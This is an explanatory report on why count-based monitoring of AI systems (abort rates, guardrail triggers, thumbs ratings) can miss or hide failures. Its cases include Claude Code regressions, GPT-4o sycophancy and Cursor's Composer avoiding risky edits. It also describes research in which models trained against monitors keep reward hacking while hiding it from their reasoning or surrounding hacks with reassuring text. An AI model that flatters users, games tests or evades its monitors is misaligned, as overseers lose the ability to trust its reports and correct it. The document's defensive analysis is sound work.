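On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long Claude reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

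On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

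The third decision, on 16 April, was to instruct Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in a final answer. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from Claude's instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. An evaluation found this problem, but only because complaints had already prompted Anthropic to investigate.

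Anthropic had begun investigating reports in early March, but again couldn't easily separate them from ordinary complaints, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most terminal sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible, but Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

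A falling abort rate could have made the lower effort setting look like an improvement. In Anthropic's study of interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. If the normal abort rate was 6%, those interruptions would account for about 1 percentage point. If shorter waits prevented half of them, the rate would fall by 0.5 points. With n·s = 0.2, the lower setting would have to cause failures in about 2.7% of turns to bring the rate back to 6%.

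The deletion bug would have been hard to see in an overall abort rate because it affected only sessions that had been idle. If one turn in ten belonged to such a session, and the bug spoiled a tenth of those turns, it would have caused failures in 1% of all turns and raised the rate by 0.19 percentage points. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The share of input that the system had to reprocess could be measured directly, so an alarm on it might have given an earlier warning than one on aborts.

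### Interruptions and rule violations in one set of logs

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. Its title was "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The post drew on an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). The post is the best public evidence that user aborts and rule-based triggers can rise during a real decline in quality.

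TechRadar presented the figures as AMD's analysis and quoted Laurenzo as saying that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences. But the data seem to come mainly from one person. Ben Vanik (2026) published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* with a note that Claude had produced the text from "my extensive data". The text covers four projects between 30 January and 1 April.

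The interruption rate rose more than twelvefold. The table also shows how many files Claude read per edit and how many of its edits were to files it had not recently read.

| Period | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 0.9 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 1.9 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 5.9 | 2.0 | 33.7% |
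| 24 March to 1 April | 11.4 | 1.6 to 2.0 (weekly) | not given |

The measures in the last two columns don't depend on whether anyone was watching the agent. They support the view that the extra interruptions reflected worse work, because an agent that edits files without reading them is more likely to break something. Signs of frustration also increased after 8 March, from 5.8% to 9.8% of the user's prompts.

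The timing only partly fits Anthropic's later explanation. The sharp rise in interruptions after 8 March came a few days after Anthropic lowered the effort setting, and the rate nearly doubled again around the time of the deletion bug. But interruptions had already doubled, and reading had fallen by more than half, in a period mostly before all three changes. Either Anthropic's list leaves out something that affected this user, or the work had changed. Files read per edit also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, when Vanik thought Claude was working well. One engineer's figures can therefore change a lot without any known fault.

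In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March, Vanik ran five to ten or more across ten projects, then cut back to supervising single sessions when the results were poor. Someone watching one session closely will catch and stop more mistakes than someone watching ten. Some of the rise in interruptions after 8 March could therefore have come from Vanik distrusting Claude and watching it more closely, in addition to any further decline in Claude's work.

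The baseline is also weak because it covers only two quiet weeks. Other figures in the analysis imply about 16,000 tool calls in that period, and therefore only about 15 interruptions, although chance still cannot explain the rise from 0.9 to 5.9. The analysis also counts every interruption as a correction of a mistake, whereas in Anthropic's much larger sample, corrections and missing context together accounted for only 32% of interruptions.

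Vanik counted rule violations with a "stop hook", in effect a home-made output guardrail against giving up early. Hooks are small programs that users can attach to Claude Code, and Anthropic's documentation lists a stop event that occurs once per turn. Vanik's hook searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" or "known limitation". If it found one, it stopped Claude from ending the turn and sent it an instruction to keep working.

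The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. The lack of earlier triggers is weak evidence, because Vanik added each phrase in response to something Claude had just done. If nobody wrote the rules until the trouble began, they could not have fired earlier. Searching the stored messages from February for the same phrases would give a fair comparison. The totals also disagree, since the listed categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

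Some firings were probably false alarms, because Claude would trigger the hook by writing "existing bug" even if the bug really had been there before. The daily count ranged from 2 on 16 March to 43 on 18 March, although the default effort setting was the same on both days. Much of this variation must have come from the amount and type of work Claude was doing.

In a reply on the developer forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed Vanik's explanation for the decline. The analysis linked the decline to a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users, but Cherny said the setting affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. Since the hidden reasoning was also missing from the files on users' computers, Claude could have wrongly concluded, when analysing those files, that there had been no reasoning. The analysis also estimated that Claude's reasoning had become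 about 67% shorter by late February, before Anthropic hid it. Cherny pointed to two changes that could have affected its length. From 9 February, Claude decided for itself how long to reason, and in early March the default effort fell to medium. He did not address the interruptions or the hook.

Vanik was right that Claude Code had become worse, but probably wrong about one of the main causes. If Anthropic had seen a rise in aborts, it would still have had to work out why.

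Vanik proposed that Anthropic monitor stop-hook violations across all users as an early warning. This would require one fixed list of phrases, because a count based on users' own rules would rise whenever they added new ones. The abort rate could similarly rise without anyone having judged the work, if programs that interrupt Claude automatically became popular. In the discussion below Cherny's reply, one developer described a program that does this whenever the word "pragmatic" appears in Claude's reasoning.

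The signal may also not have been visible outside this one set of logs. One demanding user's interruption rate rose twelvefold, but the rate appears to have stayed roughly stable over the same months in Baumann and colleagues' broader set of open-source coding sessions, which probably leaves out some of the worst ones. Anthropic might have seen the decline in its heaviest users' sessions, but an alarm on the overall rate could easily have failed to trigger.

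### Flags on a single account

Guardrails can also fire repeatedly without leading to an effective response. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with a confidence above 90%. They also allege that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT neither ended the conversations nor started any emergency procedure.

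OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had circumvented its safety measures in violation of its terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT.

If the allegations about the flags are accurate, the classifier detected the danger and the failure came afterwards. An alarm on the total number of flags would not have helped. If a service recorded 100,000 self-harm flags a day, 20 more in a week would increase the weekly total by about 0.003%. The increase would be obvious in a count for that account alone, where weekly flags had risen roughly tenfold.

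An operator that counts flags per account would still need a rule for what to do when the count rises, such as having a trained person read the conversation the same day. Some of the flagged accounts would belong to novelists, counsellors and people flagged by mistake, so the operator would need enough staff to review them all. For a danger this serious, a single high-confidence flag could justify a review.

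### How often people find failures before monitors do

The study of generative AI cloud services mentioned earlier, by Yan and colleagues (2025), covers many production incidents, so it gives a better indication than individual cases of how often automated monitoring misses a failure. Sidhu and colleagues take the 38.3% that people reported as a sign of systematic gaps in automated coverage, but monitors found the majority. Cloud services often fail in ways that are easy to count, such as refusing connections or responding slowly, whereas an answer that is wrong but well written produces no error message.

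*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs. The assistant is built from language models and has about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send messages to its owner. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person found about 70% of them by looking at the output as a user would.

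In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the software saved the error messages in place of notes. A language model assigned to find themes in the notes then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine report. The job ran on a schedule, so nobody could press stop, and the text was fluent enough to pass for a normal report.

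In another case, the assistant saved a note in a file that happened to control its behaviour. For the next 13 hours, it answered every message with a code that the system removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. The abort rate would have been zero because there was no answer to stop.

Wu's checks could also fail without anyone noticing. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour, but 67 of those checks ran an empty piece of code and reported success for months. In the 60-day failure, which affected backups, the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools, and the software recorded their empty output as normal. Similarly, an operator whose guardrail has not triggered for a month cannot tell from the count alone whether the filter is broken or there was nothing harmful to catch.

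The 70% is a rough figure from one unusual system. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so people were almost certain to find most of them. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents themselves, and Wu acknowledges that a less attentive owner might have found fewer.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) describes an attempt to automate this kind of reading. The program searches the assistant's output for signs of known failures, such as error codes in a report, and passes suspicious text to a language model for judgement. It recognised all six examples of failures it was designed to catch and raised no false alarms on four harmless examples, but it missed all four failures of a new kind.

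Wu then let the program raise real alarms, but it raised none on the 12 days observed. Wu did not count this as a success, because precision is undefined when there are no alarms. Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, 16 (for example, a job that never ran) left no trace in anything the user would read, so a guardrail that checks text would have missed them.

### The failures missing from the record

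The table summarises the cases. The durations for Anthropic's failures run from the start of the problem to the first fix, while those for Wu's incidents run until someone noticed.

| Failure | Signals that rose | Signals that stayed normal | Who noticed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Complaints | Evaluations | Users | 30 days |
| Claude: corrupted text | Complaints | Evaluations | Anthropic, after complaints | 8 days |
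| Claude: faulty token selection | Complaints | Evaluations | Anthropic, helped by user reports | 9 or 17 days, depending on the model |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Complaints; interruptions in one set of logs | Internal tests showed only a slight decline | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Complaints; faster use of limits | Code reviews, tests, staff use | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code: word limits | A broader evaluation | The original evaluations | Anthropic, during its investigation | 4 days |
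| ChatGPT: *Raine* (alleged) | Self-harm flags on one account | Not known | The moderation system | Flags over about four months |
| Wu's 22 incidents | Usually none | Tests and automated checks | A person reading the output in about 70% | 13 hours to 60 days |

Complaints dominate this list partly because companies tend to publish a postmortem when many customers have noticed a failure. If an abort alarm goes off an hour after a bad release and the operator withdraws the release, few people outside the company will hear about it. Wu's collection has the same bias by design, since it excludes failures that a test caught immediately.

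Failures that nobody has detected are also missing, and including them would lower the detection rates of both the alarms and the users. Wu points out that the study excludes any failure still undetected when it ended, so some failures may have gone undetected for more than 60 days.

Suppose a company has 100 failures in a year. Its abort alarm catches 20 within hours, users report another 30 after several weeks, and nobody discovers the other 50. If the company publishes only the 30 that users reported, the alarm will seem to have caught none, although it caught 20% of all failures. An internal list of all 50 known failures would overstate the alarm's detection rate as 40%. The company could discover the other 50 only by examining sessions that no alarm or complaint had flagged.

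## What happens when the counts become targets

An alarm that misses some failures can still be useful if the misses are accidental. But once a training process optimizes for the count, or a team or attacker has a reason to change it, the count can improve while failures increase.

### Training on user feedback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained a model on user feedback in April 2025 and then relied on similar feedback to check the result. The company used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes the model more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. The score combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

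OpenAI considered thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause.

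Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and an A/B test with a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, which measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though their main worry was its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because the signals from users were positive.

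The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

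User feedback therefore contributed to the mistaken launch and also helped OpenAI discover the problem. OpenAI doesn't break down the feedback it received that weekend, but a user can explain in a written complaint that the model is too flattering, whereas a total of thumbs ratings shows only how many people approved.

### Why a training signal can't check its own result

Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 90% of the time, and users approve of 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. If training raises accuracy to 95%, approval rises to 78%. If training leaves accuracy at 90% but makes the wrong answers more agreeable, so that users approve of 60% of them, approval also rises to 78%. Nobody could tell from the approval rate alone which of these had happened.

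A rise in user approval may be reasonable evidence of better answers until approval becomes a reward. Training then favours whatever raises approval, including flattery, so a later rise mainly shows that training succeeded in raising approval. An A/B test with new users doesn't solve this, because they are likely to enjoy the same flattery.

An abort rate would have the same problem. If a developer penalised a coding agent whenever a user pressed stop, the agent could learn to make fewer mistakes, but it could also learn to avoid difficult edits.

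Cursor, which makes a code editor, has seen a similar effect with other user signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before the share of turns with edits could collapse.

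Composer also learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with such calls from the data it collected. An operator who discarded aborted turns as incomplete might create a similar loophole, since an agent would not be penalized for provoking an abort on a task it was about to fail.

### Penalising what a monitor detects

A guardrail can become a target in the same way if a developer penalises a model whenever the guardrail fires. The closest example from a large AI company involves the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which developers search for signs of reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes.

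To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on this reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run, not part of any production model, in which the scoring process could see the reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

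If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, so a monitor that counted only those hacks would have shown a fall of about 10%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a fall of 61%.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from only two runs.

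Scoring the reasoning doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well it could monitor them, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the outside reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI still expects monitoring to suffer if the pressure is strong enough, and it had found in earlier research that strong supervision of the reasoning can teach models to hide their intent.

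### From monitored reasoning to guardrails

The Gemini result is only indirect evidence about most guardrails, because they check answers or actions. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested a closer case in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the tests. The model wrote no reasoning, and it received a penalty whenever a monitor, either a probe or a larger language model, flagged its answer. In most runs, the model still learned to overwrite the tests.

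When the judge was the monitor, the model often surrounded its hacks with reassuring text. It added an explanation after the code in 29% of hacks and printed labelled test cases in 21%, compared with 5% for each in runs without a monitor. Hacks with these features were slightly more likely to get past the judge.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and erred at random. These did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate at the start, because the model could not learn a pattern in random mistakes. Real guardrails make mistakes that follow patterns. If a filter tends to miss harmful instructions written as fiction, a model trained against it could learn to write more fiction.

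Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive behind this. In a simplified version, breaking a safety rule earns the model an extra reward g, the monitor catches the violation with probability r, and being caught costs a penalty P. Breaking the rule pays on average if

g > r·P

Suppose the reward gained by breaking a rule, g, is 0.4 and the penalty when caught, P, is 1. If the monitor catches 90% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.9, so breaking the rule lowers the model's expected reward. If the model happens to produce a kind of violation that the monitor catches only 20% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.2, which is less than the gain. Training then reinforces that kind of violation, and more training can make the model less safe.

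The trigger count could fall even as more harmful answers reach users. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful answers a day and its output guardrail catches 90. After training against the guardrail, the model produces 150, and the guardrail catches 45, or 30%. Correct triggers have fallen by half, while the harmful answers that reach users have risen from 10 to 105.

A low reading is therefore weak evidence once a model has trained against the monitor. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalised a model for settling on its answer suspiciously early in its reasoning. Six training runs all ended with a median monitor score of zero, but the share of answers that exploited a weakness in the tests ranged from 9% to 94%. Only separate tests that were not part of the reward could distinguish the good runs from the bad ones.

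The claim that commercial guardrails would fail in the same way is an inference. These experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, on tasks with a known loophole, and neither study tested a company's own filter. Evasion is also not inevitable. Wong and colleagues used better-designed monitors in two other tasks, medical advice and writing biographies, and sometimes reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

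If a guardrail isn't used in training, the model has no direct incentive to evade it. But a developer who builds many candidate models and releases the one with the fewest triggers still creates some pressure toward evasion, though less than training against the guardrail would.

### How organisations can lower a count

An organisation can also lower a count without changing the model. Some of the best-documented examples come from Facebook, which uses automated filters and user reports to find posts that break its rules.

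Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* summarises internal Facebook documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2021. The documents showed that two years earlier, Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the technology news site Slashdot, which also cites the Journal, Facebook added steps to the reporting process, and complaints fell sharply. The changes made its AI look more successful in public statistics.

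One such statistic was the proactive detection rate, the share of removed posts that software found before any user reported them. Suppose software finds 800 hateful posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 200. The rate is then 80%. If a longer reporting form cuts the removals from reports to 100, the rate rises to 89% (800 out of 900), even though the software is no better and 100 more hateful posts stay online.

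Facebook (2021) denied that it had deliberately misrepresented its progress. It said that it publishes prevalence, a measure of how much hate speech people see, so that others can judge the company by it, and that prevalence had fallen by almost 50%. Prevalence is the better measure for this purpose because a longer complaint form doesn't lower it.

Raising a filter's threshold also reduces its trigger count. In early 2025, Meta began requiring more confidence before it removed posts, partly by raising the thresholds of its automated systems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by half and removals fell in a range of policy areas. Meanwhile, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, partly because of the effort to reduce mistakes. Meta announced the change in advance and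 gave its reasons, so this was not gaming. But someone who saw only the removals could have thought that users were breaking the rules less often.

The choice of denominator can make the same errors look large or small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and that about 1 in 10 removals was a mistake. Both figures are correct, and Meta published them together, but a company that published only the first would make its errors seem much rarer.

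The table applies these methods to AI systems.

| Change | Effect on the count | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less prominent stop button | If half of those who would have pressed stop don't find it in time, the abort rate falls from 6% to 3% | Possible for AI; Facebook's longer reporting process is a documented parallel |
| Higher filter threshold | Fewer triggers, but more harmful answers may reach users | Documented at Meta, where the stated aim was fewer mistakes |
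| Merged events | 300 blocked requests from one account become one trigger | Possible |
| Larger denominator | 6,000 aborts are 6% of 100,000 turns but 0.6% of a million agent actions | Possible; Meta's two error rates show how much the choice matters |

Each of these changes can have a legitimate purpose. Merging events, for example, stops automatic retries from inflating a trigger count. Companies that test self-driving cars face similar choices about which driver takeovers to report.

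### Users and attackers

People outside the company can move the counts too. Suppose an operator's guardrail normally produces 1,090 triggers a day, and its alarm goes off at 20% above the average of the last four weeks, or 1,308. A real attack that added 300 triggers would set it off. If someone sends harmless requests that cause 1,000 extra triggers a day for a month, the average rises to 2,090 and the threshold to 2,508. The same attack would now bring the count to only 2,390, so the alarm would not go off. The harmless requests could also lead the operator to loosen the filter, since nearly every trigger that reviewers read would be a false positive.

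Coordinated aborts could instead make a sound update look bad. If 400 accounts each start and stop five extra turns a day, the abort rate of a chatbot with 100,000 daily turns will rise from 6% to about 7.8%. In the earlier example, a failure would have to occur in almost 10% of turns to have the same effect. If the operator also trains on feedback, users could coordinate to change the model itself, for instance by giving a thumbs-down whenever the chatbot disagrees with a political claim.

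These scenarios follow from how the counts work and are not reports of actual attacks. An operator can limit the damage by capping how much each account contributes to a count and by keeping a fixed baseline alongside the rolling one. Reading a random sample of triggers also helps, because a flood of harmless requests is much easier to recognise from the text of the requests than from the total count.

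### Protecting a signal

The most direct protection is to keep monitoring signals out of training rewards and staff bonuses. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google does use these signals to strengthen its defences. If a monitor catches a model overwriting a test, for example, engineers can repair the test so that the trick no longer works, without teaching the model to hide what it does.

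The separation is hard to maintain. OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning despite having a policy against it, and discovered the error only with a new automated system. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic. A developer with such a policy therefore also needs software that checks what each training run rewards.

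If a developer trains on user feedback, it should reserve other measures for checking the result. Cursor tests each new version of Composer on a set of evaluations before releasing it. A reserved measure helps only if flattery and other shortcuts that raise the reward are unlikely to raise that measure too. Thumbs ratings from a separate group of users would not meet this condition, but ratings from experts looking for sycophancy could. Even a good reserved measure loses value if developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions, because they will also select for lucky scores.

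Pairing each count with a measure that should get worse if someone games the count also helps. Meta now publishes the precision of its removals next to prevalence. A higher threshold for removal should improve precision, but prevalence should rise if too much harmful content gets through. An AI operator could pair guardrail triggers with the number of harmful answers that reviewers find in a random sample, and the abort rate with the share of tasks that reviewers judge successful. At Cursor, the share of turns in which Composer edited any code served this purpose by exposing the model's habit of asking questions to avoid risky work.

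Operators also need to record every change in how they define or measure a count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* attributes an earlier rise in the same figure to better measurement, not to people seeing more of the content. Reviewers can check such an explanation by labelling the same sample under both the old and the new rules.

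None of this helps if managers overrule evidence that conflicts with their preferred metric. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches when testers' impressions or imperfect measurements indicate a problem, even if A/B tests look good.

### The case for training on feedback

Leaving user feedback out of training would be a real loss, because feedback is plentiful and simulated tasks are a poor substitute for real users, whose behaviour is hard to imitate. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a Cursor model that suggests code as people type. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject.

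Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that training Composer on live feedback increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The model also became about 10% faster. These figures come from an A/B test, so a change in the mix of users probably doesn't explain them. But the model had also been trained on users' reactions, and a model could improve on the first two measures by attempting only easy edits. The results would be more convincing if independent reviewers had also found the code better.

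Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught when people use a model for real work. They note that cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, but real users complain about it, and each complaint helps the company fix the reward. The argument is strong for software, because developers often discover quickly that code doesn't work. It is weaker for personal advice, where someone may never learn that a flattering answer was wrong.

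OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o failure by planning to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce failures that people later regret, but it would do little about false beliefs they never question.

A coding company can therefore reasonably train on feedback if it checks the results with tests and reviews that are not used in the reward. A company whose chatbot gives personal advice should limit how much user approval counts in training until independent reviewers have checked whether the answers people like are also good for them.

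## Driver takeovers as a safety measure in self-driving tests

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving because of a failure or a safety need, so the reports are in effect a public record of aborts. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports, and journalists and campaigners used them to rank companies, although the DMV said they were not designed for that. In April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that abolish the reports.

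### What the reports contain

*Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, summarises the legal definition of a disengagement as any instance in which a driver turns off the autonomous mode because the system has failed or because safe operation requires it. The definition covers taking over to avoid a cyclist but not taking over at the end of a shift.

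Every company with a testing permit must report, whether or not its cars have a safety driver. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports leave out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as tests of less automated cars. They also leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer its cars to the public.

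The California Code of Regulations required companies to describe plainly what led to each disengagement and to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. Companies also had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

The table shows some of the results, which Consumer Watchdog and The Robot Report took from DMV data. The 2024 and 2025 figures are from Consumer Watchdog's 2026 article on Nuro. Reporting years end in November.

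| Year | Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2016 | Delphi | 3,125 | 178 | 18 |
| 2020 | Waymo | about 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2020 | Cruise | about 770,000 | 27 | 28,520 |
| 2020 | Aurora | 12,208 | 37 | about 329 |
| 2024 | Nuro | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| 2025 | Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
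| 2025 | Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

A company's disengagement rate can get worse while its cars improve. If the company moves the routes its cars handle best out of testing and into public service, the remaining test miles will tend to be the difficult ones. Waymo's rate was worse in 2025 than in 2020, and three times Zoox's. Chance can't explain the gap between the two companies, since Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements at Waymo's rate. But by 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver, and those miles don't count toward the rate, so the rates alone don't show that its cars were worse than before or worse than Zoox's.

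### Why the figures do not compare

The Robot Report points out that each company decides for itself what a disengagement is, so companies differ in which takeovers they count. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* distinguishes true safety interventions, which keep the car from crashing or breaking the law, from precautionary ones, in which the driver only fears trouble. A company can also replay a takeover in simulation and leave it out of its report if it concludes that the car would have coped. It will then report fewer disengagements than a competitor that counts every takeover.

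Even the California DMV has described the requirement in different ways. The definition covers failures and safety needs, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says the old rules covered any deactivation, including routine ones. A company that read the rule broadly would have looked worse than one that read it narrowly.

Routes also affect the disengagement rate, because cars have more trouble on busy city streets than on freeways. In Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, the self-driving expert Bryant Walker Smith says that to look good, he would "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do the real testing elsewhere. Test drivers' instructions matter too. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, although waiting is more dangerous.

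Together, these differences can make the safer system rank worse. Suppose companies A and B each test for a million miles, and A's system fails half as often as B's both in the city and on freeways. A tests mostly in the city and B mostly on freeways. A's drivers make three precautionary takeovers for every necessary one, and A reports them all, while B reports only the necessary ones.

| | Company A | Company B |
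|---|---|---|
| City miles | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Freeway miles | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Dangerous failures per 100,000 city miles | 10 | 20 |
| Dangerous failures per 100,000 freeway miles | 1 | 2 |
| Necessary takeovers | 91 | 38 |
| Precautionary takeovers reported | 273 | 0 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 2,747 | 26,316 |

B's published figure is nearly ten times as good as A's. Even if neither company reported precautionary takeovers, B would still look more than twice as good (26,316 miles against 10,989), only because of its routes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

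Weighting both kinds of road equally would correct for the difference in routes. A would then have 55 necessary takeovers per million miles and B would have 110. But readers of the reports can't make this correction, because they don't know how many miles each company drove in the city. Companies gave the location of each disengagement but broke down their mileage only by car and month.

### Critics and defenders

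In 2020, Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial use. Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology or distinguish it from competitors, and Aurora's chief executive called such metrics "misguided". *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, collects several of these statements and argues that the metric rewards companies for testing in easier conditions.

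Waymo had been more positive a year earlier, when it presented its lower disengagement rate as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling unusual situations (Waymo, 2019). It also called disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing", because each one exposes a problem that engineers can fix. This makes the rate hard to interpret, since a rise might also be good news.

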